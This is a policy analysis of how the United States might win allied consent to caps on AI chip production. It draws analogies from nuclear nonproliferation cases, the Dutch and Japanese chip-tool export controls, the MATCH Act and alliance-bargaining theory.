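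Many West German politicians hated the NPT, which would close off the nuclear option more firmly. In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015), Gerzhoy argues that American threats to withdraw military protection changed their minds. His evidence includes a February 1968 meeting between Walt Rostow, President Johnson's national security adviser, and Rainer Barzel, a leading Christian Democrat. Rostow warned that West Germany would break up the alliance and might itself be destroyed if it rejected the treaty and built its own bomb.

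Lanoszka doubts that this warning had much effect. West Germany had already decided against an independent nuclear force, and Barzel left the threat out of his written report to Chancellor Kurt Kiesinger. Washington and Moscow also made concessions, agreeing that the treaty would run for 25 years at first rather than indefinitely and that inspectors from Euratom, the European Community's nuclear agency, could enforce the IAEA's controls in West Germany, but Kiesinger still did not sign.

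His successor, Willy Brandt, signed the treaty in November 1969, within weeks of becoming chancellor. Brandt wanted better relations with the Soviet bloc, and signing it made that policy credible. The Nixon administration largely stayed out of the matter, and according to one American document, the "absence of pressure" reduced German resistance. The alliance still influenced the decision, because Brandt and his main adviser feared that West Germany would be isolated if it stayed outside the treaty while other allies joined. West Germany ratified the treaty in 1975 and kept its ability to enrich uranium and reprocess fuel.

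During the same years, the United States used its troops in West Germany to press the country to buy enough American weapons to offset the dollars those forces spent there. This attempt resembles a chip deal more closely. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said the United States could not accept the loss of gold caused by its forces without such payments. West Germany signed several agreements but often fell behind on them. In the first year of the 1964 agreement, it paid $267 million of a promised $1.14 billion. A compromise in 1967 let the United States bring home 35,000 troops. The threat to reduce protection had persuaded West Germany to sign agreements more easily than it persuaded it to pay, and a government under similar pressure might agree to chip quotas and then fail to meet them.

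### Japan keeps its reprocessing plant

China's bomb also worried Japan, and American retrenchment in Asia after 1969 worried it more. Japan signed the NPT in 1970 but put off ratifying it. It asked for progress on nuclear disarmament, security guarantees for states without nuclear weapons, and equal rights to civilian nuclear technology. Meanwhile it developed enrichment and reprocessing, which gave it nuclear latency, meaning it had no nuclear weapons but could build them fairly quickly.

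The United States supplied about 90 percent of Japan's imported uranium and enrichment services, so it could have pressed Japan hard, but it chose not to. American officials feared a backlash in Japanese politics, and the two economies were so closely connected that sanctions would have hurt both. Nixon and Kissinger also cared little about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Opposition to ratification came mainly from the right wing of Japan's governing party, which objected that the treaty would bind Japan for 25 years, while the United States could leave the alliance on a year's notice. In April 1975 Foreign Minister Kiichi Miyazawa went to Washington to seek reassurance. He returned with a public statement that the United States would defend Japan against both nuclear and conventional attack.

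Of the four cases, this one comes closest to exchanging a security promise for nuclear restraint. Japan asked for a promise and received it, and its parliament ratified the treaty in June 1976, fourteen months after Miyazawa's visit. But the promise only restated an existing commitment, and the most hawkish legislators still voted against the treaty. Prime Minister Takeo Miki also needed the nuclear industry's support and an inspection agreement that treated Japan no worse than the Euratom countries.

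A year later the United States asked Japan for a sacrifice that ratification had not required. Japan had built a reprocessing plant at Tokai and was ready to test it with used fuel, but Carter opposed the spread of reprocessing. Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda called the plant "a life or death issue" for a country with little energy of its own. In September 1977 the two governments agreed that Japan could run the plant for a two-year trial and would postpone its programme for reactors that produce more plutonium than they use. A 1972 agreement gave the United States the legal right to stop the plant, but Washington valued the alliance too much to exercise that right.

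### Were promises or threats more important?

Four cases are too few to show how often guarantees work, so political scientists have also compared larger numbers of countries. *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (Bleek and Lorber 2014) combined a statistical analysis with a study of South Korea and found that states with guarantees were less likely to seek nuclear weapons. *Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation* (Reiter 2014) examined alliances, foreign troops and foreign nuclear weapons separately, and found the clearest link with restraint where a protector had stationed nuclear weapons on an ally's soil. South Korea does not fit that finding well, because Park started his programme while American nuclear weapons were still in the country.

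Simple counts suggest that guarantees are far from sufficient to secure nuclear restraint. Gerzhoy found that 12 of 27 American clients (44 percent) explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War, a figure cited in Miller's review of Gerzhoy's work (*Article Review 50*, 2016). By Lanoszka's count, five of fourteen NATO allies had at least considered getting them by the 1970s, compared with one of seven members of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact.

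These counts do not show that guarantees fail, because protected states differ from unprotected ones. Suppose 60 percent of threatened states would explore building nuclear weapons without a guarantee and 40 percent would with one, while 10 percent of safe states would without one. If Washington protects all the threatened states and none of the safe ones, researchers will observe a rate of 40 percent among protected states and 10 percent among the rest. Guarantees will seem to encourage states to explore nuclear weapons, even though they reduced the rate among threatened states by a third.

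Bias can also make protection look more effective than it is. The United States may prefer to protect governments that it trusts or that depend on its trade, and some of those would have stayed non-nuclear anyway. Researchers can control for things like a rival's military strength, but they can't easily measure how frightened a government is or how much it trusts Washington. Omissions in the data can also exaggerate the effect of protection. Gerzhoy notes that many datasets leave out West Germany's interest in the bomb, which makes a protected state that explored nuclear weapons look like a success.

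Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, applied similar reasoning to threats. He analysed a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000 and argued that American sanctions mostly work before anyone imposes them. Once Washington had made the threat credible in the late 1970s, governments that depended on the United States avoided starting weapons programmes. Those that started them anyway had little to lose, so sanctions against them usually failed. A study of imposed sanctions alone would therefore underestimate the threat's effect. Lanoszka disputes part of this account. The United States confronted South Korea and Taiwan quietly, so other governments may not have learned much from their treatment. Taiwan also started secret enrichment work despite the new American laws.

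Gerzhoy argues that to keep an ally from building a bomb, its protector has to threaten to leave if the ally builds one and promise to stay if it does not. In his account, a threatened ally has a reason to want both a guarantee and a bomb, because it can never be sure that its protector will stand by it. The threat to leave works best on allies that depend heavily on the protector's forces.

Lanoszka objects that fear of abandonment drives allies towards nuclear weapons, so threatening to abandon them could make the problem worse. He thinks economic and technological pressure works better on allies that are vulnerable to it. He also finds that preventing an ally's interest in nuclear weapons is easier than ending it later.

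Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, put more weight on whether the protector shares all of an ally's serious threats and is strong enough to deal with them. If so, they argue, the ally is unlikely to want nuclear weapons. Miller points out that West Germany is a difficult case for this theory. It faced the same enemy as the United States, was protected by a treaty and hundreds of thousands of American troops, and still wanted more control over nuclear weapons.

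The four histories support parts of each account. South Korea's renewed interest in the bomb under Carter suggests that restraint is fragile when protection looks uncertain. Taiwan's compliance in 1988 shows that a dependent state may give in without a security guarantee. The strongest evidence that pressure worked in both countries concerns nuclear supplies and finance. West Germany and Japan were richer and harder to pressure, and they accepted the NPT when it suited their own politics. A similar but milder exchange continues. In the Washington Declaration of 2023, South Korea reaffirmed its NPT commitments and the United States promised it closer consultation on nuclear planning.

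### How far the analogy reaches

Nuclear weapons and security guarantees are both meant to deter attack, so an ally that trusted the guarantee would lose little by giving up the bomb. Chip factories mainly provide income, jobs and technical skill, which a promise to fight for South Korea would not replace. Taiwan is a partial exception because of the silicon shield, the idea that the world's need for its chips deters an attack or ensures help against one. A credible guarantee could replace that protection, but not the export earnings.

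The allies also gave up something they did not yet have. (Ukraine, by contrast, gave up Soviet warheads that were already on its territory, and the 1994 Budapest Memorandum offered it security assurances rather than a guarantee.) South Korea cancelled a reprocessing plant before it was built, and the plant had little commercial value. A French official told the Americans that there wasn't much money in reprocessing sales. Washington could reward South Korea for giving up the dangerous part of the nuclear business by offering it the profitable part, power stations. Under a chip cap, the ally would have to limit the profitable part of its business.

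Japan's plant at Tokai is therefore a better comparison than its ratification of the NPT. The plant was a finished industrial facility that the government considered essential to the economy, and American pressure delayed and restricted its use without closing it. Taiwan did close a working reactor in 1988, but it was a research reactor and earned nothing close to a chip factory's revenue. On this evidence, the United States would find it easier to stop allies from building new chip plants than to make them cut production at existing ones. A cap would therefore meet less resistance if it took effect before planned factories opened than if it left finished ones idle.

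Washington would also find threats more awkward to use. It could withhold reactor loans and heavy water without much harm to itself, but American companies are the largest buyers of AI accelerators and depend on the factories it would be threatening. The allies knew in the 1970s that the United States would be safer if they had no bomb, but they would now see that an American threat to disrupt TSMC or SK Hynix could damage the American economy as well as their own.

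Chip production might be easier to monitor than nuclear work. Taiwan hid its nuclear work in small laboratories, and American intelligence needed an informant inside the institute to learn its full extent. An advanced chip factory is enormous and relies on a few foreign suppliers, so a government could not easily conceal a new one. Hidden production inside a known factory would be harder to detect than a new factory, which is why the proposals for a cap rely on inspectors and wafer records.

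## How did the Netherlands and Japan come to accept limits on chipmaking tools?

Dutch and Japanese limits on selling chipmaking tools to China are the closest precedent for allied consent to a cap. At American request, the Netherlands has limited sales of advanced tools since 2019, and Japan has done so since 2023. Washington shared intelligence with the Dutch, restricted its own companies first and later threatened to apply American law to foreign companies. There is no evidence that it offered either country a defence commitment in return.

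### The Netherlands withholds a licence

In late 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell an EUV lithography machine to a Chinese customer. The first Trump administration tried to stop the sale. Evertiq's *Dutch cancel ASML chip-equipment sale to China* describes at least four meetings in which US officials, including Secretary of State Mike Pompeo, lobbied against it. According to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*, White House officials showed Prime Minister Mark Rutte a classified intelligence report on the possible consequences of China acquiring ASML's technology when he visited Washington in July 2019.

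The Dutch government stopped granting licences for EUV sales to China that year without announcing a ban. In January 2020 the foreign ministry was still dealing with ASML's request (DutchNews.nl, 2020), and China's ambassador was warning that politicised trade would eventually damage relations. The government needed no new law because EUV machines were already on the control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate their controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses. ASML also lost no existing business, because it had never shipped an EUV machine to China.

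### The understanding of January 2023

In October 2022 the Biden administration barred American companies from selling China advanced AI chips and the tools to make them. It had consulted its allies but acted alone. *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, a paper by Gregory Allen and Emily Benson for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says it did so because Chinese companies were buying equipment as fast as they could before controls arrived, and because it wanted to prove that it would not ask allies to bear costs it refused to bear itself.

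Acting alone was risky for the United States, because Dutch and Japanese companies could have developed replacements for the American tools and taken over the Chinese market. Allen and Benson thought China would probably need decades to replace those tools by itself, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. The Dutch and Japanese similarly worried that if their own companies left the Chinese market, foreign competitors might take their place and eventually overtake them technically, as Benson told the *New York Times*.

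Both governments agreed to join the controls on 27 January 2023, after talks in Washington with American national security officials, according to *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing Chip Technology* (Swanson, 2023). They published nothing, and some officials preferred to call it an "understanding". Secrecy probably made Chinese retaliation less likely. People with knowledge of the deal confirmed two of its terms to CSIS: the Dutch and Japanese would not sell China substitutes for the forbidden American tools, and they would restrict their own advanced lithography machines.

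The second term went beyond EUV to deep-ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, the next most advanced type, which print through a thin layer of water. Only Dutch and Japanese companies made them, so a joint restriction left China without another supplier. China's leading lithography company, SMEE, was more than fifteen years behind. Washington had put SMEE on a trade blacklist in December 2022, which cut its access to foreign parts. Allen and Benson think this probably made it easier for the Dutch and Japanese to agree.

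The Wassenaar Arrangement can add chipmaking tools to its control list only if every member consents, and Russia is a member. The Netherlands and Japan used national powers instead, as CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* describes. In June 2023 the Netherlands issued a regulation under an article of EU law that lets member states control exports for reasons of public security. Japan used a 1949 foreign trade law to require export licences for 23 types of equipment, including tools for lithography and for cleaning, coating and etching wafers.

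Japan's decision was controversial at home. In *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, Sojun Park (2026) writes that some policymakers and business leaders feared it would provoke Beijing and hurt companies that relied on Chinese customers. Park argues that if Washington wants its allies to keep cooperating, it should offset the uneven costs that its controls impose on their economies.

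### Older machines and repairs

American officials soon asked for more than the understanding covered. The Dutch government had licensed ASML to ship three advanced DUV machines to China before new Dutch restrictions took full effect in January 2024. Weeks before that date, American officials asked ASML directly to cancel shipments, and it cancelled some, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Capital Brief's *US pressured chip equipment provider to halt China exports*.

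In April 2024 the Biden administration urged the Netherlands to stop companies from servicing sensitive machines that Chinese customers had bought before the controls (Fortune, 2024). Lithography machines need regular calibration, spare parts and software updates, so a ban on servicing would gradually reduce what existing factories can produce. The two governments were still arguing about the ban in 2026.

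In a dispute over older immersion machines, the Netherlands accepted a restriction it had not chosen and in exchange regained the right to administer it. In October 2023 the United States claimed control over exports of two more ASML models to advanced Chinese factories, arguing that the machines contained American parts. In September 2024 the Netherlands introduced its own licence requirement for the same models, so ASML could again apply to The Hague instead of Washington.

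### What American law can reach without consent

Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims control over goods made abroad with American technology. In 2022 the Biden administration used the rule to bar foreign companies from selling China certain advanced chips that relied on American software, technology or inputs. Taiwan said it would support enforcement. At that point the rule covered only chips, so Washington still had to persuade the Dutch and Japanese to restrict sales of their chipmaking machines.

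In December 2024 the administration extended the rule to foreign chipmaking equipment that contained even one American-origin chip. A chip counted as American-origin if an American machine helped make it, which, as CSIS notes, covers effectively every chip on earth. Washington exempted Japan, the Netherlands and other countries it trusted to run similar controls, but not South Korea or Taiwan. The same package restricted HBM sales to China, which limited exports by SK Hynix and Samsung without an agreement with Seoul.

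The Commerce Department used this power again in November 2026, in a rule that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote. A January 2025 rule had required foundries and packaging companies to presume that any advanced logic chip was a restricted data-centre chip unless they could show otherwise. The new rule gives them fewer ways to rebut that presumption when the chip's designer lacks American approval, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

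The change targets Chinese companies that order chips through shell companies in third countries. Gu's *美国新规收紧中国芯片企业海外代工渠道 影响何如？* (2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Caixin, notes that several Chinese AI chip designers had still been using Samsung's and TSMC's supply chains. South Korean companies may lose business too. Packaging companies on an approved list had offered a fast route for clearing chips from third-country designers. Lee's *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다* (2026) reports concern that narrowing this route will hurt Samsung's foundry and South Korea's packaging industry. The rule took effect on 19 November, three days after the department filed it, and needed no approval from Seoul or Taipei.

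These rules determine who may buy chips but don't limit how many a factory may make. Washington could try to turn them into a cap by requiring a licence to export accelerators to any country and issuing only a fixed number of licences. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 came close to this by requiring licences worldwide and limiting how much computing power most countries could import. Industry and partner governments protested, the Trump administration declined to enforce it, and the November 2026 rule formally repealed most of it.

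Even a rule of that kind would leave the largest market, the United States, open. Export controls cover goods that leave the United States or move between foreign countries, so they would not stop TSMC from filling orders for data centres in Texas. Congress would have to limit imports as well, or American buyers would get the chips that the rule kept from other countries.

### The Dutch fight the MATCH Act

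In April 2026, members of both parties in the U.S. Congress introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act. The bill would give allies that make chipmaking equipment a deadline to adopt American restrictions, and would automatically trigger unilateral U.S. controls if they missed it.

| Days after the bill becomes law | What American officials must do |
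|---|---|
| 0 | Begin talks with allied governments |
| 60 | List the equipment and Chinese factories the bill covers |
| 90 | Report to Congress on the talks and on possible incentives for allies |
| 150 | Certify that allies have adopted the controls, or impose American ones |
| 240 | The same, if they have used a single extension for allies making progress |

The bill would cover every immersion DUV machine, however old its design. It would also end servicing at Chinese factories that make advanced chips and at any facility of several named companies, including Huawei and SMIC, China's largest foundry. Existing foreign-owned factories in China would be exempt, which protects Samsung and SK Hynix. Officials could lift the American controls once an ally adopted its own, but would have to reimpose them if the ally weakened its controls. The law would expire after five years.

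China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (IO+, 2026) gives a more recent figure of about a fifth. *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (IO+, 2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. Early in December, JP Morgan cut its forecast of ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 percent because it expected the MATCH Act to dry up Chinese demand for older tools. Japan's Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron could lose sales too.

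The Dutch government has resisted this request much harder than the earlier ones. In June 2026 its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, took his objections to US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and members of Congress, Sterling and Alper reported in *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill*. The Netherlands also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on chip supply chains, hoping to reassure Congress that further restrictions on ASML were unnecessary. In November the foreign ministry called laws that reach across borders "unacceptable between partners".

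The Dutch parliament then wrote to Congress that the MATCH Act could undermine the technological advantage it was meant to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). Two days later, Prime Minister Rob Jetten announced his own direct appeal. Trade minister Sjoerdsma planned a second trip to Washington for the following week and said, "The Netherlands cannot accept this law coming into effect" (Darroch, 2026, *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*).

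The MATCH Act has considerable support in Washington. Its backers moved it into the annual defence bill in July, and Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) notes that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed a set of chip export bills for that package on 3 December. Reports that Nvidia chips may have been smuggled to China had also strengthened the case for tighter controls. But Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, called the act too broad and said it might be delayed until 2027. Congress had not passed it by 8 December.

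### Why they agreed, and why they stopped agreeing

Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that the producing states take part in chip controls because they share American concern about China's capabilities and because of alliance politics with the United States. This fits the decisions of 2019 and 2023 fairly well. The Dutch based their 2023 regulation on public security, and in 2025 their government intervened to take control of the chipmaker Nexperia from its Chinese owner, which Washington could hardly have forced it to do.

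The 2019 intelligence report may have created some of that concern. Rutte saw it the same year the Netherlands stopped licensing EUV sales. But American officials had already been lobbying for months by then, so the timing does not show whether the report or the lobbying changed Dutch minds.

American military power may have helped indirectly, since a government that depends on American protection has reason to cooperate even if nobody makes that protection conditional on it. Allen and Benson write that the American response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine was raising Dutch and wider European confidence in the United States. They give this as a reason to hope that the rest of Europe would join the controls, but they do not say it caused the Dutch decision. In February 2023, weeks after the understanding, Rutte predicted in an article that this would be "the century of America".

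No published account describes a more explicit exchange. Swanson's sources and Allen and Benson's sources discussed market share, legal powers and types of machine, but none mentioned troops, arms or a promise of defence. The MATCH Act requires officials to assess incentives for allies but does not specify any. The 2023 terms are secret, so a private promise is possible, but it would have added little because both countries already had defence treaties with the United States. The precedent gives little guidance on how much Taiwan, which has no such treaty, might concede in return for a new commitment.

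In 2023, Washington offered the Netherlands and Japan equal treatment. It had already barred American toolmakers from selling their most advanced equipment to Chinese-owned factories, though they could still supply plants that made older chips. Each of the three governments could tell its companies that competitors in the other two countries would not take the sales they gave up. A production cap could use the same approach. Taipei and Seoul would find a cap easier to accept if the United States first limited the output of Micron and of the chip factories on its own soil.

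Threats became more important after 2023. The Dutch licence rule of September 2024 followed an American claim of authority over the same machines, and in December 2024 the United States rewarded governments that kept their controls close to its own with an exemption. The United States gives up almost nothing by granting such an exemption, since it is only declining to use a power it claims for itself. But the practice can also cause resentment. In 2026 Sjoerdsma agreed that sensitive technology should stay out of dangerous hands, and his complaint was mainly about who decides Dutch export policy.

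Dutch resistance also grew as compliance became more expensive. The Netherlands gave up EUV sales that had not begun, then sales of its better immersion machines, and is now fighting to keep its remaining sales and service contracts. This resembles the nuclear cases, in which allies gave up planned facilities more readily than working ones. Other things also changed, including the governments in both capitals, so cost may not be the whole explanation.

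### Selling less to a rival, or less to everyone

The tool controls left most of the market open. ASML could sell the machines it withheld from China to TSMC, Samsung, Intel and Micron, which were all expanding. Allen and Benson thought that subsidised factories in the United States, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan might, with luck, replace the lost Chinese orders entirely. A chip cap would leave no other buyers for the withheld output. It would also cut demand for tools in every country at once, so the Netherlands and Japan would lose far more than they did in 2023.

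The Dutch campaign against the MATCH Act gives a rough idea of the resistance to expect. The prime minister, the parliament and the European Commission all became involved over a forecast that ASML would lose 10 percent of its revenue in two years' time. Chips are a much larger part of the economy in Taiwan and South Korea than ASML is in the Netherlands, and a freeze at today's output could cost their companies a larger share of future sales.

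Shared concern about China would also be a weaker reason for allies to accept a cap. It persuaded them to restrict chipmaking tools because the restrictions preserved a Western lead. A cap would restrain American AI companies as well, and if China stayed outside it, that lead would shrink. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, already argues that limiting sales only pushes Chinese companies to develop their own tools faster. The allies would need a different reason to agree, such as fear of AI. Washington would also have to explain to Taiwan why it should make fewer chips for the country it relies on for protection.

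## How do fears of abandonment and of unwanted war shape the bargaining?

A government that relies on American protection can fear both that the United States will fail to help it and that it will be pulled into someone else's war. A stronger American promise to Taiwan would ease the first fear in Taipei but could increase the second in Seoul and Tokyo. These fears affect how much each ally would concede in a chip deal and what it would ask for in return.

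### The alliance security dilemma

In *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, Snyder (1984) analysed the choice between supporting an ally and holding back. Abandonment is an ally's failure to help when help is due. Entrapment is being drawn, against one's own interest, into an ally's war. A state that fears abandonment can back its ally more firmly, but the ally may then take more risks and start a war the state wanted to avoid. Holding back makes entrapment less likely but gives the ally less reason to help in return.

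Snyder argued that a vague commitment gives a state more bargaining power over its ally, while a firm one gives it more leverage over its adversary. Strategic ambiguity therefore gives Taipei a reason to accommodate Washington. A clear promise would remove some of Washington's leverage over Taipei, so American negotiators would want to settle the chip limits before they made the promise, or at the same time.

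The state that needs the alliance more usually has to give more. Snyder's example is France before 1914. France needed Russia more than it needed Britain, so it strengthened its alliance with Russia by promising more itself, but strengthened its ties with Britain by getting Britain to promise more.

Stronger states need their allies too, though usually for a different reason. The United States has an interest in keeping Taiwan out of Chinese hands, even though it doesn't rely on Taiwan's army to protect American territory. Snyder called this kind of interest indirect dependence. He wrote mainly about Europe and cautioned that alliances elsewhere worked somewhat differently.

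### Security in exchange for freedom of action

Miyaoka's *A Review of the Autonomy-Security Trade-off Model* summarises and criticises James Morrow's 1991 theory of unequal alliances as a trade. In this theory, the weaker state gains security and the stronger one gains autonomy, meaning freedom to pursue the changes it wants in the world. In return for protection, the weaker state might host military bases or let its protector influence its policies. A chip quota would be a concession of this kind, since the ally would give up some control over its most valuable industry.

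Morrow tested the theory on 164 alliances formed between 1815 and 1965. He expected unequal alliances to last longer than equal ones, because a change in the weaker state's forces hardly affects what it provides its ally, whereas two equal allies have to renegotiate when one grows stronger. American alliances since the Second World War have lasted more than 40 years on average, compared with less than 10 for alliances that other states formed between 1815 and 1944, according to Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank. The difference fits the theory, but the long Cold War could also explain much of it.

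Japan fits this pattern less well. Miyaoka points out that it has greatly increased its military spending and taken on wider duties since the 1960s, yet the area of American bases there hardly changed between the mid-1970s and the mid-2010s. Japan has a reason to keep the bases because it sees them as a tripwire that would bring the United States into a war. A chip quota would not protect an ally in this way, so governments might find it harder than bases to justify at home for decades.

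### When American pressure works

American presidents have often pressed allies to spend more on their own defence. *Protection's Price* (Blankenship 2020) studies when this succeeds, using data on US alliances from 1950 to 2010. It compares each ally's military spending as a share of GDP, and its yearly change, with conditions in Washington and the ally's location.

Allies tended to raise defense spending when Congress was pushing for the United States to do less abroad. Those that shared a land border with a common enemy spent more. Allies near sea passages that the United States could use to contain an enemy spent less, which Blankenship attributes to Washington's difficulty in threatening to abandon such strategically valuable allies. The number of American troops in a country had no clear effect.

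South Korea's defence budget quadrupled from $0.5 billion in 1965 to nearly $2 billion in 1975. Japan's nearly tripled between 1967 and 1975, from $5 billion to almost $15 billion, as the United States cut its forces in East Asia. Both economies were growing quickly, so American pressure probably accounts for only part of these increases.

*Achieving burden-sharing* (Blankenship 2025) argues that threats work best when the ally thinks Washington might carry them out, when losing American help would harm it greatly, and when it trusts that complying will preserve that help. To combine these conditions, let L be the ally's expected loss from having no American protection, p its estimate of the chance of abandonment if it refuses a demand, and q its estimate if it agrees. The most it should be willing to give up to reduce that chance is (p − q) × L.

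Suppose abandonment by the United States would cost an ally $1 trillion (L), and the ally puts the risk at 20 percent if it rejects the cap (p). If it thinks compliance would reduce the risk to 5 percent, it should accept a cost of up to $150 billion. If compliance would reduce the risk only to 15 percent, the limit is $50 billion. An ally that expects the same risk whether or not it complies has no reason to concede anything, however much it fears abandonment.

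### Taiwan's dependence and its leverage

Taiwan looks like the easiest of the three to press. It faces the most direct threat, has no formal guarantee and could not easily find another protector, so its L is very large. But a US threat to leave the island to China is less believable because the United States needs Taiwan's chips. Taiwan also lies in the island chain between Japan and the Philippines, so losing it would make China's navy harder to contain.

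American rivalry with China further weakens the threat of abandonment, because pressure works best on an ally that feels more threatened than the United States does. Blankenship found that Washington was more successful at getting allies to spend on defense during the détente of the 1970s than in the early 1980s, when it was more worried about the Soviet Union and needed its partners more.

A chip deal could also reduce Taiwan's leverage. If AI companies came to need fewer Taiwanese chips, or if Taiwan moved half of its chipmaking to the United States, as Washington demanded in 2025, Americans would have less to lose from a Chinese takeover. Taipei might therefore expect compliance to raise its risk of abandonment. Pressing Taipei harder would not necessarily help, because fear of abandonment can have other effects. It helped drive Taiwan towards nuclear weapons in the past, and Blankenship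 notes that it can also push allies closer to third parties, which in Taiwan's case could include Beijing.

### Why a promise to Taipei could cost more in Seoul and Tokyo

American forces would probably use their bases in Japan to defend Taiwan, which would give China a strong reason to attack those bases. The 1960 treaty allows the United States to use them for the security of the Far East as well as Japan. South Korea also worries that American forces would leave for Taiwan and that North Korea would take advantage. In 2006 Seoul accepted that US forces in Korea might be needed elsewhere, and Washington said it respected Seoul's position that South Korea would not be drawn into a regional conflict against its people's will.

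*What Allies Want* (Henry 2020) concludes that during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1954–55, America's other allies wanted it to avoid both deserting them and dragging them into a war. Communist forces were attacking small islands that Chiang Kai-shek's troops held off the Chinese coast, and Britain, for example, wanted Chiang to give the islands up. The paper uses the crisis to test an assumption American leaders have often made, that allies want them to stand by every other ally. Too much loyalty to Taiwan could have damaged America's other alliances.

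Japan also has reasons to want Taiwan defended. Its nearest island is about 110 kilometres away, and Henry cites a warning that abandoning Taiwan could deal "a fatal blow" to the US–Japan alliance. In November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, the legal condition for using force in support of an ally.

Michael Hunzeker and Mark Christopher's *America's Taiwan Dilemma* (2025) makes an argument similar to Henry's. According to a review in Small Wars Journal (2026), they think allies judge American commitments over Taiwan more by how reliable they expect Washington to be than by its past reputation. If so, Tokyo would probably judge a new promise to Taipei by whether it made war less likely.

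If Seoul and Tokyo thought a US promise was dangerous, they might ask for more in return for consenting to a cap, such as missile defences, stronger nuclear protection or more say over how the United States uses bases on their soil. Separate agreements might be easier to reach than one pact covering all three partners. Poast finds in *Arguing about Alliances* that alliance talks tend to fail when the participants' war plans are badly mismatched, and South Korea plans mainly for war with North Korea.

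### Washington's own fear of entrapment

The United States has worried since the 1950s that Taiwan might draw it into a war with China. When it signed the 1954 defence treaty, it obtained a written understanding that Taiwan would use force only by joint agreement, except in an emergency requiring self-defence. Today American officials worry more that a Taiwanese leader might declare formal independence and expect American forces to deal with the consequences.

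Economists call this moral hazard, which means that people take more risks when someone else bears part of the harm. In a game-theoretic model by Benson and co-authors (2013), alliances can have this effect, but the same effect can also prevent war, because an aggressor may leave a state alone when an ally's support has made that state more willing to fight back. The model shows how a firm promise could make both Taiwan and the United States safer, but American leaders can't use it to predict whether Beijing would back down.

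### Does linking two issues help negotiators agree?

Issue linkage means making agreement on one subject depend on concessions on another. *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (Poast 2012) tested its effect on European alliance talks between 1860 and 1945. Earlier researchers had mostly studied signed treaties, so Poast used diplomatic histories to find failed negotiations too. The paper then compared talks that included an offer of trade cooperation with similar talks that did not. Poast's dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, reports that an offer raised the chance of agreement by 36 percentage points.

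The true effect may be smaller, because records of failed talks are often poor and historians may have missed offers that did not work. After allowing for this, Poast estimated an effect of at most 23 points. The evidence is also limited, since only 20 of 308 negotiations between 1815 and 1945 included an economic offer, and only 12 of those offers concerned trade.

Before 1860, trade offers seem to have reduced the chance of agreement by 51 percentage points, although that result rests on very few cases. Governments at the time valued freer trade less, so the offers may have had little appeal. Lower troop payments could likewise disappoint South Korea if it places little value on the savings.

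Whereas trade helped governments agree on defence in Poast's cases, a chip deal would use defence to secure an economic sacrifice, as President Nixon did with Japan. Prime Minister Eisaku Sato had publicly promised to recover Okinawa, which the United States had held since the Second World War. Nixon wanted Japan to limit its textile exports because Southern textile companies had helped him win the 1968 election. *Entangling Alliances* (Musgrave, 2010) describes how Henry Kissinger and Sato's secret envoy, Kei Wakaizumi, scripted the November 1969 summit at which Nixon agreed to return Okinawa and Sato agreed to restrain the textile industry.

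Sato insisted on keeping the textile promise secret, then met opposition at home and could not carry it out. The White House threatened tariffs and warned that angry senators might block the return of Okinawa. In September 1971 Nixon told Japan's foreign minister that Japan had until 15 October to reach a friendly settlement. Japan signed the export limits on the day of the deadline, and the Senate approved the return of Okinawa in November.

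Japan received territory back rather than a promise of defence, and it limited exports to one country rather than its total production. Even so, the bargain took nearly three years to complete and required new threats. A chip cap would affect more powerful companies, and a secret promise from their government would probably be just as hard to keep.

Nixon refused to make a similar trade with Taiwan. In April 1971 Treasury Secretary John Connally suggested threatening Taiwan and other Asian textile exporters with cuts in American forces. Another adviser had proposed offering Taiwan two or three submarines. Nixon and Kissinger rejected both ideas because they were secretly arranging talks with Beijing, which Nixon called a "much bigger game". A president who wanted China to join an AI agreement might also hesitate to bargain openly over Taiwan's defence.

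### The paradox of conditional protection

If the United States offers to defend an ally in return for chip limits, the offer implies that it might not defend the ally without them. South Korea and Japan would be accepting limits in exchange for protection that their treaties already promise. Even raising the subject could make them doubt that promise. In a dissertation on alliance commitments, Leppo surveyed South Korean citizens and found that an unreliable partner reduced their trust in an alliance agreement and made them want less military integration.

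Taiwan has no US security guarantee now, but failed talks could still leave it less safe. If Taipei rejected the chip limits and Washington then withdrew its offer of a guarantee, Chinese leaders might conclude that the United States would not fight, and strategic ambiguity would no longer deter them. Even a successful deal could raise the risk of an attack later, because Beijing might see a dispute between Taipei and Washington over quotas as a good moment to strike.

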